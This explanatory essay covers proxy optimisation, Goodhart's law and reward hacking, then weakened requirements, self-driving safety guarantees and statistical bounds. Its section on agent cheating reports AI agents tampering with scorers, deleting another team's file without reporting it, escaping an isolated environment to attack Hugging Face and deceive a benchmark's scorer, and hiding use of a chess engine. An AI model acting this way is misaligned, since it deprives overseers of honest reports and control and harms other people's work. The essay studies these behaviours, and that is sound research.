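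In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. In a real shop, this discrepancy is unlikely to be independent of product quality. Sellers of bad kettles have the most reason to buy reviews, so the kettles whose ratings most overstate their quality may be worse than average.

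Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a chat model, and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Most results looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because they could observe the scores but not the errors. They also think error and value are probably not independent in practice.

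### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a learned proxy fails. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and treated the large reward model's score as the truth.

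Their simpler method of optimisation was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. They measured how far this moved the output from the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

P(x) is the probability of answer x after optimisation, and Q(x) is its probability under the starting model. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as P puts more weight on answers that were rare under Q. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in true score follows

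R(d) = d(α − βd)

The constant α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain in true score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. Beyond that, the optimised model is worse than the original model, even if the proxy score is still rising.

These constants only illustrate the shape. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers to reach d = 5, and Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2. Their test of the formula was still strong, because they chose it using data on up to 1,000 answers and then used it to predict the results up to 60,000.

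For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found a slightly different curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d), and far more divergence for the same gain. Larger reward models and more training data led to higher true scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence. They also point out that ordinary independent noise cannot explain a true score that falls as the proxy rises. Either the errors had a different distribution, or another of the four mechanisms was involved.

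Later studies have supported the general shape of the curve and revised the details. Some developers train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the over-optimisation itself.

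Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min{log M, K})

Once K passes about log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. Because of the logarithm, extra data also adds little gain. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

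Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter model's scores as the true scores. For their smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root, although results for the two larger proxies supported the square root more clearly. The original study also used another model's scores as the true scores, and Aouad and colleagues name tests with human preferences as future work.

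### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy can also fail even when it measures everything it covers perfectly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective covers only some of them. In the paper's example, a company that recommends content places equal value on ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100.

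Suppose the company's four attributes start at 1, 5, 5 and 7, a total of 18. The highest total it could reach is 20, with 5 of each. But its proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The total may rise at first, because a small increase in revenue reduces well-being only slightly. If no attribute can fall below zero, the machine ends with about 7.1 of each attribute it counts and none of the other two. The proxy has then risen from 6 to 14.1, but the total has fallen to 14.1.

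Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Three assumptions do most of the work:

- All the attributes compete for the same limited resources.
- The proxy always rewards more of each attribute it counts.
- The machine continues until it can raise the proxy no further.

They also give the exact condition for unlimited harm, which is that the feasible states at or above each level of utility form a compact set. Roughly, this means that the world cannot keep changing in one direction for ever while remaining both feasible and at least that good. If and only if this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility down to any given level, however low, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

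In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and neither can fall below zero. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness leads to about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, but a slight gain for someone who started with 2 of each. The condition holds in both cases, so it does not establish that a given proxy will do harm. It also excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail under those functions too. Neth's alternative starts from the idea that the best feasible states do not sacrifice every feature the proxy omits.

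The proof's assumptions only partly fit the shop. Products do compete for the few places at the top of the page, so ranking by sales can push durable kettles down. But safety law sets minimum standards for some of the attributes the ranking ignores, and the shop's engineers stop adjusting the ranking long before reaching a mathematical limit. The proof is a good reason to watch the attributes the ranking omits, but we can't use it to predict how far they will fall.

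Listing every attribute would not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to a machine whose objective includes every attribute people care about, and finds conditions under which catastrophic proxies still exist. In its simplest example, the state that scores highest on the proxy is the one people rank lowest. Mild optimisation leaves outcomes spread across states, but strong optimisation concentrates them on the worst one.

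### Proxies that nobody can game

Designers might hope for a proxy that is incomplete but safe. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. This is a much stronger requirement than ranking the options correctly, as an example with three kettles shows.

| | Kettle A | Kettle B | Kettle C |
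|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Proxy score | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the kettles correctly, so if the shop must always show the same kettle first, switching to one with a higher proxy score always raises the true value. But suppose the shop may also choose at random for each visitor. Always showing B has a true value of 9 and a proxy score of 1. Showing A half the time and C the other half averages 5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score but nearly halves the true value.

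Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random mixture of behaviour is allowed, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both order all policies identically. Designers could write a proxy with the same ordering only if they already knew the goal. With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. The shop could therefore limit its ranking software to a dozen rankings it has tested, but it would lose most of the benefit of optimisation.

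The proof shows that some harmful improvement exists, but not that training will find it. To judge whether it will, designers need a less demanding standard. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan judge a proxy relative to a base policy, such as the way people already behave. They consider a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under that policy, and say reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. In their traffic example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but a policy optimised for the proxy achieves a lower true reward than typical human driving.

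### How often AI agents cheat

AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a command line, sometimes game ordinary tasks by cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often they do this. Its rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%.

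Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is much larger than that uncertainty.

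Such behaviour has also occurred outside tests of honesty. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

The spread between models suggests that gaming depends heavily on how developers build and train a model, not only on whether a loophole exists. The model with a rate of 0.8% rarely exploited the scoring rules in these scenarios, but another model, or the same one after more training, might exploit them more often.

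The rates also depend on what counts as cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. AISI uses another model to find cases and, because that model may miss some, treats the results as lower bounds. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and model judges can both be unreliable, and plants known loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

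Unclear instructions cause a further problem. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that the test measured its chess ability, and left a chess engine available. The model used the engine in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking, it used the engine in none of five attempts. Five is a very small sample, but the drop is large enough to suggest that some apparent cheating is a reasonable reading of a vague rule. However, the model never mentioned the engine in its final answers, which is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

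### Penalties for moving too far

The commonest defence is the penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Developers who use it maximise

E[U] − β · D(π‖π₀)

where U is the proxy reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β here sets the strength of the penalty.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but had no measurable effect on the true score at that divergence. It worked like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Early stopping is still useful, but developers cannot tell from the proxy score when to stop.

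The KL penalty fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a nonsense answer has a one-in-a-million chance under the starting model, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of a million. A model that gives this answer once in every thousand replies raises its average reward by about 1,000, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed reward, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence, even though their true quality may be no better than the starting model's. Developers can prevent this by capping the reward.

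Training may not find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of one in the reward models they tested. When they mixed in the best text from their search 1% of the time, the divergence was 13.35 and the average reward rose by less than 0.03. They conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why current training works as well as it does.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that the usual penalty compares actions rather than the situations they lead to. A shop could change each day's ranking only slightly and still drive the makers of durable kettles out of business over a year. They propose penalising changes in how often the system visits each state of the world. This targets the harm more directly, but someone has to decide what belongs in a state and observe it. If the shop's records leave out durability, the penalty cannot prevent its loss. Kwa and colleagues add that a KL penalty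 has the same weakness with heavy tails when applied to states.

Designers can also correct the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps updating the proxy to fit the current state of the world can gain from the machine, even under adversarial assumptions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, optimising a proxy repaired with feedback does not leave people worse off than the reference policy would. Both approaches need feedback about the true goal, which is scarce when that goal is unverifiable. The shop could get this feedback from its phone survey, but only as often as it can afford to run one.

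### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another remedy changes what the system does with the proxy. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about the true one. The robot asks which true rewards would have led a sensible designer to write this rule for the environment the designer had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

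P(true goal | written rule) ∝ P(written rule | true goal) · P(true goal)

Suppose the shop's designers wrote "prefer high ratings and low prices" when the shop sold only kettles, all of which had passed a safety test. The designers may have cared a great deal about safety tests or not at all. Because every kettle had passed, the rule served either goal equally well, so it does not help us tell which one they had. It does make it much less likely that they wanted to promote luxury goods, because it would have served that goal badly.

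The shop then adds phone chargers, some of which have never had a safety test. Putting a cheap untested charger at the top is worth 2 points under the first goal and −10 under the second, which averages to −4 if the two goals are equally likely. Software that follows only the written rule would promote the charger, while a system using inverse reward design would avoid that choice because its estimates vary widely.

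The method depends on its assumptions about the designers. The central one, stated in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), is that designers tend to choose a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. If the team copied its rule from another shop and never checked the results, the rule is poor evidence of what they want. The system also needs a list of possible goals that includes something close to the right one. If none of the candidates accounts for fire risk, the charger may score well under all of them, and the system will be wrongly confident that it is a good choice. A system that avoids every unfamiliar choice will also keep good new products off the front page along with the dangerous ones.

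Inverse reward design is most convincing as a way to detect when a proxy is being used outside the conditions its designers had in mind. It cannot determine the goal if people have never agreed on one.

### When people adopt the metric

People optimise proxies too, and may come to want the number itself. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. Someone who cares about her health starts counting her steps, and eventually cares about the count. In the shop, a manager who once looked for good kettles may start looking for kettles with 4.8 stars. Nguyen argues that this is a problem because the metric distorts what people value.

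Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases, but doubts that distortion is enough to explain it. Every proxy leaves out part of what people care about, but when the full value is too complicated to measure, people may still decide better with a proxy than without one. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes. By that standard, a step counter works well if it gets an inactive person out of the house, but becomes a problem if she walks on an injured ankle to reach her target.

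Neth's question is more useful for deciding whether to adopt a metric, because the answer depends on facts people can investigate. But Neth's model compares outcomes with a fixed true utility function, whereas value capture changes the standard by which people judge outcomes. A similar problem arises with Bob, whose view of conspiracy theories depends on whether a system has already converted him. Suppose the shop's phone survey found that only half the buyers of its 4.5-star kettles were glad they bought them. A manager who still wanted good kettles would question the stars, but one who had come to value the stars for themselves would be more likely to question the survey.

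## Weakening a requirement until it can be met

The shop has promised to rank highly the products that most buyers will be glad they bought. Better measurement and gentler optimisation bring it closer to meeting that requirement, but it can't afford a survey that would show it has succeeded for every product. The shop can also promise less, though this is harder than it sounds because other parts of the design may depend on the old promise. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000) sets out a procedure for revising goals that are too ideal.

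### What can obstruct a goal

An obstacle is a condition that can occur in the world and that prevents the system from meeting a goal. A journal may want every reviewer to return a review within four weeks, but a reviewer can have the wrong deadline in mind or never receive the request. If G is the goal and Dom is what the designers know about the domain, a condition O is an obstacle when

{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G

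{O, Dom} ⊭ false

The symbol ¬ means "not", and ⊭ means "does not entail". The upper line means that the goal fails whenever O occurs. The lower line means that O is consistent with the known facts, so it could happen. Suppose a device must sound an alarm if the pressure is too low while it is running. A silent alarm during start-up would break this goal only if the device could start up and run at the same time. It cannot, so the designers can rule out that condition.

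To find obstacles, designers ask what conditions a goal needs to succeed, then suppose that each condition fails. Van Lamsweerde and Letier give the example of software that schedules meetings. A person can attend only if the meeting takes place, the date still suits her on the day, and she has the right date in mind. This gives three obstacles: the organiser postpones the meeting indefinitely, something comes up at the last minute, or she believes the meeting is on another day.

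A list of obstacles is complete if the goal is certain to hold when none of them occurs. The aircraft designers assumed that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving on the runway. Three obstacles can make this false: the wheels are not out, they are blocked, or the plane is aquaplaning. The list is complete only if the wheels of a plane moving on the runway always turn when none of these occurs, which is another claim about the world. Designers can therefore judge completeness only relative to what they already know.

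Designers can often remove an obstacle without changing the goal. If busy participants ignore the scheduler's emails, their secretaries could answer for them, and an automatic reminder could help people who forget. Weakening is appropriate for goals that were too ambitious from the start.

### From "informed" to "informed in time"

The scheduler's top goal is that everyone the organiser wants at a meeting attends it. One of the goals beneath it covers people who know about the meeting and can make the date:

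Intended ∧ Informed ∧ Convenient ⇒ ◊ Participates

Here ⇒ means that whenever the left side is true, the right side is too, and ◊ means "at some later time". The obstacle is a participant who hears about the meeting too late. She may be free at that hour but too far away to get there.

The designers first weaken the goal so that it allows for the obstacle. They replace "informed" with "informed in time", which means that the person has known about the meeting for at least N days beforehand. This condition is harder to satisfy, so the goal applies to fewer people. Someone who hears about the meeting an hour before it and stays away no longer violates the goal.

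Then they carry the change through the rest of the goal tree, replacing the old condition wherever it appears.

| Goal | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance by informed people | People attend if they are informed and the date suits them | People attend if they are informed in time and the date suits them | Weaker |
| Invitations | Everyone intended is informed, at a date that suits them | Everyone intended is informed in time, at a date that suits them | Stronger |
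| Top goal | Everyone intended attends | Everyone intended attends | Unchanged |

Weakening the attendance goal made the scheduler's job harder. If the designers had changed only that goal, the scheduler could have sent every invitation an hour before the meeting and met all the lower goals without anyone attending.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier say that this step generally strengthens neighbouring goals and weakens higher ones. The top goal stays the same here only because it doesn't mention being informed. If the designers also accept that people sometimes fall ill, they might settle for "attends or sends an apology", and the top goal would then have to be weakened to match.

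Weakening a goal sometimes shifts nearly all of the requirement to another goal in the tree. Suppose the goal is that anyone who requests a shared resource eventually gets it, and the obstacle is that other users always get it first. The weakened goal is that a user gets the resource if nobody else takes it in the meantime. This guarantees very little, but another goal must now ensure that nobody else takes the resource. Van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest that a reservation procedure could satisfy that new goal.

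In *Risk-Driven Revision of Requirements Models*, Alrajeh, van Lamsweerde and colleagues (2016) set conditions for safely revising a goal that an obstacle can defeat. The new goal must be achievable in the domain, and the obstacle must no longer defeat it or any other goal that the designers changed. Every higher goal must still follow from the goals beneath it. They prefer revisions that change as little as possible and keep all the acceptable behaviour in which the obstacle does not occur.

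Alrajeh and colleagues give the example of a car whose software releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up, even if the air conditioning caused it. The designers could weaken their assumption about the engine to "it speeds up only when the driver presses the pedal or the air conditioning starts". This weaker assumption is true, but the software can no longer infer from the engine's speed that the driver wants to drive off. Alrajeh and colleagues therefore replace the chain of inferences with one that starts from an electronic handbrake button.

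A team could also weaken a goal until it is always met but worthless, such as "everyone who attends the meeting attends it". The preference for small changes discourages this, but someone who knows what the meeting is for still has to judge whether the weakened goal is useful.

### Forms of a weaker promise

A weaker promise can take several forms, and designers can combine them.

| Form | Example | What it gives up |
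|---|---|---|
| Conditional | People attend if they hear about the meeting N days ahead | Everything outside the stated circumstances |
| Comparative | A driverless car has no more injury crashes per mile than human drivers | Any fixed level of safety, and any assurance about a particular situation |
| Partial | A car never runs into the vehicle ahead | Protection from other harms, such as sideways collisions |
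| Responsibility-based | A car never causes a crash | Protection from crashes that other people cause |

A promise may also hold only with a stated probability or within a stated margin of error.

A conditional promise is useful only if someone can tell whether its condition holds. The scheduler has a record of when it sent an invitation, but not of when the participant read it. Partial promises carry the risk that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, because a system optimized heavily to reduce the harms a promise covers may increase the harms it leaves out.

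### Never the cause of a crash

The driving technology company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a safety guarantee for driverless cars based on responsibility for crashes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts with the example of a car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded by other cars. If one of them swerves into it, the car may be unable to avoid a crash. The only way to avoid such positions is to stay parked, so no car that shares the road with human drivers can be guaranteed never to crash.

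Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), designers promise that a self-driving car will never cause a crash, rather than that it will never be in one. They also promise that it will allow for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. The idea comes from the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others, which RSS turns into five rules. A car must not run into the vehicle ahead, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way, and it must take care where its view is limited. It must also avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another. This last rule limits how much the promise is weakened, because it applies even when the other person is in the wrong.

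The rule about the vehicle ahead requires a safe distance. The worst case is that the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still speeding up, and the rear car then brakes only gently. The smallest safe gap is

d = max{0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)}

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Smallest safe gap between the two cars | To be calculated |
| vᵣ | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
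| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 1 s |
| a | Greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | Least braking that the rear car applies afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| B | Greatest braking that the rear car assumes of the front car | 8 m/s² |

In the example, the rear car travels 20 + 1 = 21 metres during its response time and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop, which makes 81.5 metres in all. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is the difference, 56.5 metres.

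When the gap becomes smaller than d, the rear car has a response time ρ, after which it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead, provided the front car brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. Each dangerous episode starts from a safe gap and ends without a collision, so the next one also starts from a safe gap. If every driver followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no crashes.

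The weakest assumption is B, because the rear car cannot know how hard the front car can brake. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres. A follower exactly 56.5 metres behind then has 76.5 metres to stop but may need 81.5, so the cars can collide. Setting B to infinity would remove the problem by assuming the front car can stop instantly, but the gap would grow to 81.5 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They reply that regulators should set the values, which may differ between human and robot drivers and between dry and icy roads. This is a good way to decide what a careful driver may assume, and so who is to blame, but it does not protect the passengers when the car ahead stops faster than the regulator expected.

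A further objection is that "reasonable care" has no fixed meaning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the norms behind it change and that courts clarify them case by case. Even the rule that the rear car is at fault has exceptions. If the front car rolls backwards down a hill, most people would blame its driver. RSS makes its interpretation precise enough to check, but people can still dispute it.

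*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that the original proposal for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does not put the rules into formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences. It offers a logic of obligations and permissions for this purpose. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models RSS in a theorem prover and proves that cars that follow it do not collide, but the proof covers only movement along the lane and does not rule out collisions caused by sideways movement.

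The formula also treats the speeds and the gap as known, but a real car has to estimate them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing systems be able to detect any object, and that developers test each system on recorded data. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites later work that extends RSS to uncertain perception and swerving, and calibrates its parameter values against real driving.

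### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, claims that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate.

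The claim depends on how Waymo calculates the human rate. It takes police records from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The human rate includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

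The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 68% fewer crashes in its own study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which counted crashes that a driver would normally report to the police. The reduction varied widely by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers', according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a longer period and leave out crashes without injuries. Both studies are good evidence that replacing human driving with Waymo's reduces crashes overall in the places studied.

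The Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes repeated incursions into work zones and a car that tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, although the order covers only California.

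The 82% figure does not resolve the department's concern. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles for a reliable estimate. It also counts only injuries, so a car that drives through a work zone without injuring anyone does not add to the total. Even if the comparison covered freeways, an average can hide a serious fault in one situation. If cars entering closures had caused 50 more injury crashes over those 271 million miles, the overall reduction would still have been about 77%.

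The department needed a promise that the cars would stay off closed roads, which a comparison with average human driving cannot provide. Waymo itself acknowledges that the comparison does not establish that its cars are safe enough, and says it judges this separately before releasing new software.

### The shop's new requirement

Kästner says in *Gathering Requirements* that replacing an unrealistic ranking requirement with more measurable properties is more honest about what the system can achieve. He also suggests accepting reviews only from past customers and taking the age of reviews into account. Together with the survey, these ideas lead to a new requirement:

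> Show products in descending order of the lower 95% confidence bound on the share of recent verified buyers who are satisfied.

A buyer is verified if their purchase appears in the shop's order records. A buyer is satisfied if they answer yes three months after delivery, as in the shop's survey. Only answers from the past twelve months count as recent.

The lower bound is roughly the smallest true share that the answers leave plausible, if the buyers who answered are like a random sample. One standard formula, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, is

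L = [s + z²/(2n) − z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where s is the share of satisfied buyers among n answers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% bound.

| Satisfied buyers | Share | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 0.510 |
| 31 of 31 | 100% | 0.890 |
| 368 of 400 | 92% | 0.889 |

Ranking by the share alone would put the kettle with four happy buyers above the one with 368. The bound reverses that order because four answers are weak evidence. It also replaces the survey's arbitrary rule of giving no score to products with fewer than 100 answers.

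The shop can check from its own records that it has met this requirement, but it no longer promises several things that customers might expect:

- A higher place does not mean a better product. It can also mean that the shop has more answers about the product. A new kettle needs 31 satisfied buyers out of 31 to overtake the one with 368 out of 400, even if it is the better kettle.
- The ranking does not reflect the opinions of people who bought nothing or ignored the survey. If unhappy buyers are twice as likely to answer, a kettle that pleases 70% of its buyers will have a bound of about 0.53 after 10,000 answers.
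- The answers may not be honest. A seller can still pay people to buy a kettle and praise it.
- The product may not last. A kettle that breaks after four months can still have a high score.
- The product at the top may not suit a particular customer, because the score is an average over many buyers.

As with the meeting scheduler, weakening one goal makes others more demanding. The survey has to reach enough buyers of each product, and the order records have to identify those buyers correctly. The shop also needs a separate way to show new products to customers, because a kettle at the bottom of the list may never get 31 answers.

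## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability or bound

The shop could promise that its kettle assistant rarely misleads customers, and say how rarely. It can't promise that the assistant never will, because no test could cover every question customers might ask. The shop already uses this kind of guarantee when it ranks products by a 95% lower bound on the share of satisfied buyers.

### What a clean test supports

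Suppose experts check n of the assistant's answers and find that none is misleading. If the true rate of misleading answers is p and the answers are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean answers, the bound is just under 1%. An assistant that misled 1% of customers would have had a 4.9% chance of passing that test. A single misleading answer among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Ruling out very rare failures this way takes many more trials, about three million clean ones for a bound of one in a million.

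The bound also assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. Three hundred questions about kettles are weak evidence of how the assistant handles phone chargers, and 300 rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 300. Some customers will also try to trick the assistant in ways the testers never thought of.

Repeated testing can also make the bound unreliable. Suppose the developers try 20 versions of the assistant, each of which misleads 1% of customers, and give each one a fresh test of 300 questions. The chance that at least one version passes is 63%. If the shop releases that version and quotes the bound from its clean test, the bound will be unreliable because the version passed by luck.

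### Algorithms that can return no solution

One remedy is to choose a solution with one set of data and test it, once, with another. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, propose a framework for learning algorithms that keep a promise about their own results. A later version appeared in *Science* in 2019. They call the algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Each one must satisfy

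Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the solution it produces, such as a trained model. The function g measures undesirable behaviour, and a solution is unacceptable if its value of g is above zero. The tolerance δ is the largest acceptable probability that the algorithm produces an unacceptable solution. The user chooses g and δ, and the algorithm's designer has to make sure that this probability stays at or below δ. A doctor using the algorithm can therefore set a limit on harm without knowing the statistics needed to enforce it.

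A typical Seldonian algorithm works in three steps:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to find a candidate that performs well and looks likely to satisfy the constraint.
3. It uses the second part for a safety test, which calculates an upper bound on g that holds with confidence 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

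Suppose the shop sets g to the share of misleading answers minus 5%, with δ = 0.05, and 3% of the held-out answers are misleading. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of the errors, adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the measured share. With n = 1,000 held-out answers, the upper bound on the share is 6.9% and the assistant fails. With 10,000, it is 4.2% and the assistant passes. Student's t-test would give a bound of about 3.9% with only 1,000 answers, but it relies on an approximation. Thomas and colleagues use both methods.

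In their first experiment, the researchers used data on 43,303 students to predict university grades from nine entrance exam scores. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The researchers defined undesirable behaviour as a difference of more than 0.05 grade points between the average errors for men and women. Their algorithms kept the difference within that limit, with a guarantee that holds with approximately 95% probability.

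In the second experiment, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A standard learning algorithm often proposed treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. By the 3/n rule, 200 trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 1.5%, but only for patients who behave like the simulator.

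Thomas and colleagues say that the framework does not prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. The limit on grades applies to averages, so an algorithm can satisfy it while making large errors about individual students. An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would never violate its guarantee, so users also need to know how often it finds a solution.

### Setting a threshold with calibration data

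Conformal risk control changes when the system acts on the model's output, but not the model itself. In the shop, a second model could give each draft answer a risk score. The system would send answers scoring at or below a threshold to the customer, and staff would handle the rest.

To set the threshold, the shop needs a calibration set: n past answers that experts have labelled as misleading or acceptable. For each possible threshold, it counts the errors, meaning the misleading answers that would have reached a customer. It then picks the highest threshold for which

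(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the risk budget. With 999 labelled answers and a budget of 5%, the shop can allow at most 49 errors.

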